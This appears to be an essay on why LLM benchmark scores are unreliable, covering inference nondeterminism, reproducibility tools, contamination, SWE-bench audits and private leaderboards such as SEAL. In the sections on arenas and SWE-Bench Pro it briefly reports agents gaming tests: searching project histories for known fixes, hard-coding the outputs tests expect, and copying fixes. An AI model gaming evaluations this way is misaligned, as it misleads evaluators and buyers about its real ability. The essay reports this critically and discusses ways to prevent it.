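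By default, the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, estimates the error from the choice of questions by repeatedly resampling them and recalculating the score. Running the model several times on the same questions instead measures how much its answers vary. While developing Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute, Lambert and colleagues ran 14 models three times each. Across runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a gap of about 1 point between scores announced by two companies as noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run noise by about two thirds, but it doesn't reduce the error from having too few questions.

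Published outputs also make it easier to compare two models. Suppose a second model scores 83% on the same 500 questions. From the two percentages alone, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be luck. With the results for each question, a reader can look at only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the second model was right on 25 of these and the first on 10, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If the counts were 65 and 50, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the gap would remain doubtful.

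### Why the same prompt gets different answers

At temperature 0, a model should write the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this by sending an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

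The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its chips divide up long sums. The probabilities computed for the next token therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can affect which one ranks first, and everything after it may change too.

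Many engineers had blamed the variation on chips that run calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and getting exactly the same result each time. The explanations it criticized included one in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper varied the batch size and the hardware directly, so its measurements hold up whether or not that explanation is right.

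Both birthplaces in the Feynman answers are correct, so a difference in wording doesn't always change a score. Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary by running four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, one reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, or fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the two reasoning models' standard deviations were 1.0 and 1.6 points, somewhat less than the error from the choice of questions. The other two models varied by less than 1 point. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so two runs have more places to diverge.

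*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a much larger figure from Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. Swings that large are probably not typical of long tests, given the results on MATH500.

### Fixing the order of the sums

Yuan and colleagues found that using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones eliminated the variation on AIME and reduced it to at most 0.23 points on MATH500. They also released a program that stores the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits.

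Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. But in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Developers of software for running models soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for serving open models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option in that rival program. *LLM-42* (2026) instead checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. That is efficient on a server where only some requests need them, but in an evaluation they all do, and according to *CoRun* (2026), checking every request is slower than fixing the order of the sums for all of them. *CoRun* uses padding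 to keep the calculations the same shape. The newest of these systems, *Detent* (2026), advertises "near-stock speed", so the slowdown that made evaluators reluctant to use such methods may be disappearing.

The Thinking Machines Lab method gives the same result every time on one setup, but another GPU or software version may give a different one. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that answers also change with numerical precision, and offers a correction that takes little extra computation and narrows the difference without removing it. An evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet can't change how the company's servers add up numbers.

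Evaluation can also be too deterministic. A single answer at temperature 0 shows only one of the answers a model might give. If a model would get a question right in 51 out of 100 random tries, its most probable answer might earn full marks or none. Some models also perform worse at temperature 0, and Qwen's documentation tells users not to use that setting, as Lambert notes. LMSYS offers a sensible compromise by letting the user set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. An evaluator can then run the model at its normal temperature with several seeds, and other people can repeat each run.

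### Missing settings and moving services

Most disagreements between published scores have mundane causes. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Every Eval Ever* that the difference came from the programs that ran the test. Hugging Face compared three versions of MMLU and found that the choice of version even changed the order of the models. Open Evals reports differences of up to 7 points for one model between prompts that had the same content but differed in details as small as writing "A." instead of "(A)".

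A reader could allow for such choices if evaluators reported them, but they usually don't. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 reporting formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% identified the service or software that ran the model. When every result is counted equally, 98% didn't identify the service or software. Companies have had reasons to withhold such details. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* repeated rumors in 2024 that major labs used custom prompts for important mathematics tests.

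Tests of agents involve even more settings. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 6 to 15 points when evaluators gave agents three to five times as long. Lambert also reports that bugs in vLLM kept the tool-call success rate of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, below 20%. Fixing the bugs raised the rate to 99.9% with no change to the model.

Even a carefully reported test of a commercial model can become impossible to rerun. The company can withdraw the model, update it under the same name, or pass some prompts to another model, as happened in Artificial Analysis' tests of Claude Fable 5. Other people can still mark the old answers again if the evaluator saved and published them, which is why Biderman and colleagues recommend doing so.

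### Could a stranger recompute the score?

The LM Evaluation Harness comes closest to open, deterministic evaluation. Each task has a short file that names the source of the questions and sets out the prompt, answer key and scoring rule. An evaluator who publishes that file and the version of the program has disclosed nearly everything about the test. The harness can also save every output. Its maintainers, Biderman and colleagues, choose default prompts but don't decide which tests matter. They give first priority to prompts that the people who train models agree on, partly because those people are harder to persuade than independent evaluators. This makes new scores comparable with the ones companies publish, but it also gives those companies some influence over how their own models are tested.

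HELM, from Stanford University, has its own selection of benchmarks and publishes a record of each answer. Batzner and colleagues tried to reproduce its scores for three models on 14 benchmarks, comparing question by question. On one benchmark they couldn't compare anything, because the data software had changed the order of the rows and the same instructions now selected different questions. On another, the Pythia models had scored zero because HELM's records contained empty answers from them, while the local copies wrote answers and got a few right. If HELM had published only averages, those zeros would have looked like ordinary bad scores. On a third, WikiFact, about 92% of the scores matched, and random sampling probably explains the rest. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says the results "aligned nicely" overall.

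Epoch AI publishes logs of the tests it runs itself. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains that readers can open each question and see the prompt, the model's response and the score. At the time, the public code could differ slightly from the code Epoch had run, but outsiders can still check the scoring from the logs. They can't do this for all of the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the models' developers supplied some of the scores.

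Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever as a standard format for recording test results from any source, though it doesn't run tests itself. Its public database held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they also made the model, how they accessed it, the settings and what the score means. It can also link to a file of individual answers. When two results conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the collection would cost up to $370,000, so reusing old results could save a lot of money. But the format accepts incomplete records, because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results, so whether someone else can recompute a score depends on what the original evaluator saved.

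Outsiders can recompute a leaderboard from the votes Arena has made public, but they cannot recompute its current leaderboard. LMArena lets anyone use and change its ranking program, Arena-Rank, and provides a short example that ranks models from the votes it published in July 2025. However, the program takes a finished table of votes, which Arena prepares separately.

Being allowed to rerun a test is little help to someone who can't afford to. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests costs more than $100,000. For the most expensive tests, published outputs may be the only practical way for outsiders to check a score.

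### Which complaints against arenas it answers

Open evaluation with a fixed rule eliminates hidden scoring. Anyone can read the rule and, if it is bad, show which answers it marked wrongly. Every model also gets the same questions, so unequal numbers of appearances are not a concern. An evaluator can test an old open model years later, which avoids the distortions that retired models cause on Arena.

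A deterministic scoring rule also removes voters' taste from the score, so an answer earns nothing extra for bold type, length or flattery. But it does favor models that write answers in the expected format. According to Biderman and colleagues, some developers trained their models to match the format of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, down to its separator tokens. This bias is easier to correct than voters' taste, because evaluators can change the format and run the test again.

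Deterministic evaluation has no votes to rig, but an agent can still cheat a fixed rule. On SWE-bench, where models repair real software, one open model searched the project's history for the eventual fix in 24% of its attempts, according to Lambert. Agents have also written programs that hard-code the outputs the tests expect. Evaluators can reduce such cheating by removing files the agent doesn't need and running the tests in a separate environment. Published records help others catch the cheating that remains.

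Open evaluation only partly addresses the complaint about selective disclosure. Once a model is public, outsiders who can afford it can run the tests its maker left out of the announcement. But they can't see how many unreleased variants the company first tried on the public questions. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants on 500 questions, and any two variants get different results on 115 of them. The best will score about 3 points above the average by luck. New votes on Arena gradually correct for this kind of luck, but an outsider who reruns the winner on the same fixed questions gets the same lucky score, which seems to confirm the result.

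Open evaluation also makes conflicts of interest less worrying, though it doesn't remove them. An evaluator that takes money from labs can still choose tests that favor them, but it can't easily misreport the labs' results if the answers are public. Publishing the questions does risk contamination.

An open test with a fixed scoring rule may still not measure anything a buyer needs. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert thought their benchmark scores were too close to help anyone choose between them. The differences that mattered appeared when people used the models, especially on long tasks. Biderman and colleagues complain that popular knowledge tests resemble school exams more than the way people use language models. They also regard the community's turn to arenas and other ways of formalizing intuition as an indictment of existing benchmarks.

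Fixed rules can test part of how well a model handles ordinary requests. IFEval, which Open Evals praises, asks for free text that must meet conditions a program can check, such as a word count or the use of certain keywords. A program could check that a wedding toast is under 200 words and names both partners, but not whether the guests would enjoy it, which Arena's voters can at least judge.

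## Leaked test questions, and the case for and against hiding them

When evaluators publish their questions, anyone can check the scores, but the questions also tend to end up in training data. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, comes from American contests posted on the web. MMLU comes from practice tests for exams such as the US medical licensing exam. A company that trains on most of the internet can hardly avoid including these questions.

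Suppose two models can each solve 60% of some kind of problem without having seen the answers, but one has memorized the answers to 10% of the test questions and the other has memorized 40%. The first scores 64% and the second 76%, so the leaderboard shows a 12-point gap between two equally able models.

An early sign of leaked questions came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Truong, Wang and colleagues recall in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved all 10 easy problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, luck would produce a split this clean about once in 185,000 tries. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a broader study of HumanEval and a similar set of programming problems. Models did much better on the problems that most resembled their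 training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the difference may be because common problems are also easier.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing any answers by training it on problems with the same format and subjects. Bansal and Maini cite several studies of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in which models with good scores did significantly worse when researchers altered the problems.

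Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%. A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that are marked correct in the key, which it can do if it has memorized the key. When these mistakes matter most, the test is also close to saturation, with the leading models' scores bunched near the maximum.

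### SWE-bench Verified, from August 2024 to February 2026

In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to resolve it. Human programmers had already solved each problem, and the evaluator grades the model with the tests they wrote at the time. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. Others check that nothing else broke. The model never sees the tests, and it gets the point only if all of them pass.

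Those programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and some of the tests reject other good fixes. In one task, users of a machine-learning library complained that it ignored a setting. To pass, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion it couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt, with SWE-bench's creators, to remove flawed tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. They chose 500 of the rest and released them on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o's best score on these 500 was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original set. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

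The new set became a standard number in launch announcements. Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

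| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |

One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. One wide test checks for three bug fixes that the original programmers made at once, but the task description mentions only one of the bugs.

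The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If no model could solve any of them by following the task description, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. That would explain much of the slowdown.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on the full set. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, a web framework.

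OpenAI then looked for memorized answers more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

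This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised their scores or whether it helped one company more than another. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mentions a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals, especially the makers of open models, look better than they are. But OpenAI's own model also showed contamination, and readers can compare the published transcripts with the real fixes.

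OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still includes the test in its capabilities index.

### The replacement lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test from Scale AI. Liu (2026) advertised the endorsement two weeks later in *Introducing Scale Labs*. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted by an outsider the day after OpenAI's recommendation, had already reported serious problems from an audit of 100 random tasks, apparently done with a lot of help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One test asked whether 3 was missing from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and wrongly required the answer "false".

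OpenAI's own audit followed in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Engineers judged 249 of these broken (34.1% of the public set), and AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

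The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a test with that many broken tasks. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let bad work through. By their count, a correct solution could fail in another 24.7%, so a model working only from the descriptions could score at most about 75%. The agents' count puts that ceiling at about 77%. Unless the reviewers were too harsh, the top model must have guessed or remembered some hidden requirements, or found the answers somewhere.

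The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. After Artificial Analysis switched to a different test, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 on the index, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the test, but the errors it found are real.

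Scale doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the audit. Its leaderboard now uses a second version of the test, and Scale Labs lists the top three models at 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1%. The margins of error are about half a point, so the differences are too small to rank the three models.

### An audit trail for every score

Neither of OpenAI's 2026 audits gave outsiders a list of the bad tasks. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published only its findings this time, whereas in 2024 it released all its reviewers' notes. Ganhotra proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people checked the test, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assumed, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remained. If part of the test was cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would publish a second score for that part.

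The second score could make a large difference. Suppose two models each solve 404 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they tie at 80.8%. The first passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, perhaps from memory, and the second passed none. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first model scores 89.2% and the second model scores 96.7%.

Scores on the same benchmark have been based on different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch used 484, because some tasks didn't run properly on their systems. If a model solves 357 of 477 tasks, it scores 74.8%, but its score on all 500 could be between 71.4% and 76.0%.

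Companies already publish parts of an audit trail. Ganhotra found footnotes about memorization in the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, next to scores that the companies advertised anyway. The same announcements included results on internal tests that nobody else can check, such as GPT-5.5's 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Ganhotra wants the rule to cover these tests too. That would help, but readers would still have to take the company's word for both the score and the audit.

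Publishing the list of discarded tasks does little harm, because nobody should be using them, but it is riskier to publish the unstated requirements of tasks still in use. A note that a test expects a function called `get_annotation` would help readers judge the test, but it would also give the answer to anyone training a model. An evaluator who wants to keep using a test therefore has a reason to keep at least part of the audit secret.

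### How secrecy can discourage gaming

A developer can't memorize questions it has never seen. Keeping the questions secret can also change how it prepares, even if it knows roughly what they might cover.

Suppose a lab has 100 hours to improve a model, and its gain on a subject is the square root of the hours it spends there. If it knows the test covers only coding, it spends all 100 hours on coding and gains 10 points. If the evaluator will secretly toss a coin to choose between coding and law, spending all 100 hours on coding gains 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. Spending 50 hours on each subject gains about 7 points whichever way the coin lands. The lab therefore works on both subjects, which makes the model more broadly useful.

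Truong and colleagues review several economic models with similar results. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer chooses at random between two sets of weights for judging a worker's tasks and doesn't reveal the choice. This can work better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks suit them. In another, by Braverman and Garg, some randomness is necessary to get the most accurate judgments for the effort people spend manipulating them.

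The condition about risk may not hold for companies competing for first place. Suppose, in the example, that a rival is certain to gain 8 points. A lab that splits its time gains 7 and always loses, but one that spends all its time on coding wins half the time. If only first place is worth advertising, the lab should gamble on coding. Secrecy probably works better on developers who want respectable scores in every area.

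Truong and colleagues also cite two models in which secrecy does harm. A hidden rule can be less accurate than a public one if its owner doesn't know what people believe about it. People who share information can also work out more of the rule than people on their own. In AI evaluation, that would favor a company that has had many models tested and can compare their scores. Knowing the subject of a test also sometimes leads a developer to make its model better at that subject, a benefit that secrecy could remove.

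### SEAL's private questions

The data company Scale AI opened the best-known closed ranking, SEAL, in May 2024. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), it promised private questions, written by experts, that "can't be gamed". According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, SEAL covered 11 models and had four leaderboards, for coding, Spanish, following instructions and mathematics, with about 1,000 questions each. Only the mathematics questions had right answers. For the other three leaderboards, Scale's annotators compared two models' answers and judged which was better and by how much, so SEAL began largely as a closed arena with paid expert voters.

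Secret test questions can leak without ever appearing on the web, because a provider can record the questions sent to its servers, just as it can record arena prompts. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) called this "indirect data leaking" and reviewed published research to see how much test data researchers had sent to OpenAI in ways that allowed the company to train on it under its policy. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, but it can pay experts to answer the questions.

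SEAL's rule is that a model can appear only if its developer is encountering the questions for the first time. From the start, Scale allowed exceptions for major launches when it thought the risk was low, and said it would gray out those models and note the risk. On the current leaderboard page, Scale Labs repeats the rule without mentioning the exceptions, and says that Scale now combines private questions with open-source ones.

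How Scale applies the rule is unclear. Its leaderboard for professional reasoning in finance ranks Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder 1.0, all made by Meta. If Scale tested them one after another on the same private questions, only the first should qualify. Scale may have replaced the questions, made exceptions or applied the rule only to some question sets, but it doesn't say which on the page.

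Meta also owns nearly half of Scale. Muse models led five of the leaderboards in October 2026 and took the top three places on three of them, which cover finance, law and support for people in crisis. Meta's models may simply be good at these tasks, and they led none of the coding leaderboards, so this is weak evidence of favoritism. But outsiders can't investigate when the questions or grading are private. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta had no preferential access to anything and that Scale would treat it like any other customer.

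The owner of a test also controls how it runs. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* announced that one of its agent programs would allow newer models, such as GLM 5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark, 500 steps per task instead of 250. More steps can only help, so older models that Scale doesn't retest are at a disadvantage. Scale disclosed this change, but readers depend on it to disclose future changes too.

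### Selling both the lessons and the exam

Bansal and Maini worry about unintentional bias. A company like Scale pays people to write answers that its customers train their models on. If the same people, or people given the same instructions, later judge those models, they may prefer answers that sound like their own.

To test this, the researchers invented two data companies and used language models to play their staff, GPT-4o for one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other. Each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B). Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results:

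| Judge | Preferred A, trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred B, trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

A finished 7 Elo points ahead of B when GPT-4o was the judge, but B finished 81 points ahead when Claude was. That is a very large gap by the standards of Arena's leading models.

Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and take this as evidence that both judges favor their own side. But the two figures aren't independent, because both come from dividing 93 by different totals. GPT-4o chose model A 93 more times than Claude did, and since each judge made 803 choices, Claude must have chosen model B 93 more times than GPT-4o did. The experiment shows one disagreement between two judges. The models could have been equally good and only Claude biased, or B could have been better and only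 GPT-4o biased. A third judge with no connection to either model could have helped settle which judge was biased.

The effect is probably smaller at a real company. Answers from a hundred annotators vary more than 10,000 answers from a single language model, and AI companies buy data from many suppliers. When OpenAI cut ties with Scale after the Meta deal, a spokesperson said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). On the other hand, the two invented companies acted in good faith and kept the test questions out of the training data. Bansal and Maini didn't see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings, though that was before Meta bought its stake.

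They recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests, just as financial firms must separate some of their divisions. Publishing the statement would take almost no effort. Scale's leaderboard page names Meta as one of the labs it evaluates, but doesn't seem to mention that Meta owns nearly half of Scale.

### Hide the questions, publish the design

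Truong and colleagues argue that people who debate whether tests should be public or private fail to separate a test's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method for combining the results. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures this. The researchers want evaluators to hide the content, so that nobody can train on it, and publish the design, so that people can judge what a score means.

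They compare five tests, including the SAT, the US college admissions exam, and the face-recognition tests run by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

| Test | Is the content hidden? | What can outsiders learn about the design? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Yes, while in use | Detailed specifications, and studies of how scores predict college grades |
| NIST face recognition | Yes, often even afterward | Protocols, error measures and long reports, including on demographic bias |
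| SEAL | Mostly at launch, now partly | General methods and broad task categories |
| Chatbot Arena | Partly, since users keep writing new prompts | Rules, scoring method and some of the data |
| HELM | No, apart from some medical questions | Nearly everything |

The SAT's owner can show that students with higher scores tend to get better grades in college. A similar study of a coding test would check whether companies get more useful work from the models that score higher. Without such evidence, an evaluator can describe its methods at length and still leave a buyer unsure what the score predicts.

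Truong and colleagues are less convincing about Chatbot Arena. They write that it releases all its prompts and votes, but it releases only a fraction of them. They also think that its public scoring formula invites providers to optimize for the formula, and conclude that evaluators should keep scoring formulas and reporting rules private too. But even without the formula, providers would know that winning more votes raises their scores. The public formula also let outsiders estimate the gain from private testing. The worst problem with that testing was that Arena hid the abandoned variants' scores.

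### Who checks the hidden part?

SWE-bench Verified is a hard case for Truong and colleagues' proposal. At least 82 of its 500 tasks had serious flaws, mostly in the hidden tests that decided whether an answer was right. Yet it would have looked excellent to anyone judging it only by OpenAI's 2024 account of how it chose the tasks, which was unusually good. Truong and colleagues count answer keys and matching rules as content, so their proposal would hide the part where most of the mistakes were.

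Outsiders found mistakes in SWE-Bench Pro within a day because its main set was public. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the full test also includes 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups and 858 tasks that Scale keeps for later analysis. Scale built these 1,134 tasks in much the same way as the public ones. If 30% of them are also broken, about 340 have errors that nobody outside Scale can find.

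An auditor could detect flaws in a secret test without seeing all of it. If 16.4% of the tasks are flawed and the auditor examines 50 chosen at random, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 1 in 8,000. The auditor would have to choose the sample, because the test's owner could pick the 50 best tasks. The auditor would also need skilled reviewers. Three developers had approved each of those 82 flawed tasks in 2024, and OpenAI found the flaws only after six or more engineers had looked at each task.

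Scale said at SEAL's launch that it planned to have trusted third parties review its work. Truong and colleagues still describe external review as planned.

NIST is a better model for a trusted third party, because it is a government agency with no commercial stake in the results. It also avoids the leak through providers' servers. Companies submit their face-recognition programs to NIST, which runs them on photographs the companies never see. An evaluator could likewise run open-weight language models on its own computers. But companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over their best models, so an evaluator has to send them the questions. After the first test of a company's model, the questions are no longer fully secret from that company.

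### Fresh questions and delayed release

The most direct remedy is to write new questions. Scale did this with GSM1k, a set of grade-school math problems in the style of the public GSM8K. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that some well-known models showed signs of overfitting to GSM8K. The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, since otherwise a lower score could just mean a harder test.

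When Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks but only 14.9% of those from startups' private code, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though Claude's could be. The private result may be a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar code, as Scale says, but startups' commercial code could also be harder to work on. Scale also held back 858 tasks, which would make a better comparison because they come from the same kind of open-source projects as the public ones. If models improved much faster on the public tasks than on the held-back ones, the likely reason would be contamination or tuning. Scale doesn't plan to put results for the held-back tasks on its public leaderboards.

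Evaluators can also make developers less likely to train on public questions by accident. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that tell developers to leave a file out of their training data. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither would have helped with the `edit_only` task, because GPT-5.2 seems to have learned about that parameter from Django's own release notes. For SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, Scale chose projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on the code. In its February check, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization in these tasks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The licenses may explain this, or the test may have been too new for much of it to have leaked.

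With delayed release, an evaluator keeps questions secret while they are in use and publishes them afterward so that outsiders can check old scores. Scale has adopted a limited version for SEAL Showdown, its leaderboard based on users' votes. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, promises that Scale will never sell or share data from the past 60 days that is of the same kind as the live leaderboard's. This protects recent prompts but doesn't commit Scale to publishing older ones. Developers who buy the older prompts can still learn what kinds of questions people ask, which probably doesn't change much in two months.

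If an evaluator published its retired questions, outsiders could catch mistakes and favoritism, though only after the scores had been used to sell models. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answer key before the first test would let the evaluator prove later that it hadn't changed them. Once the questions were public, it would need a new set for the next round, and good questions are expensive. OpenAI has experts write the tasks for GDPval, its test of professional work, and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".
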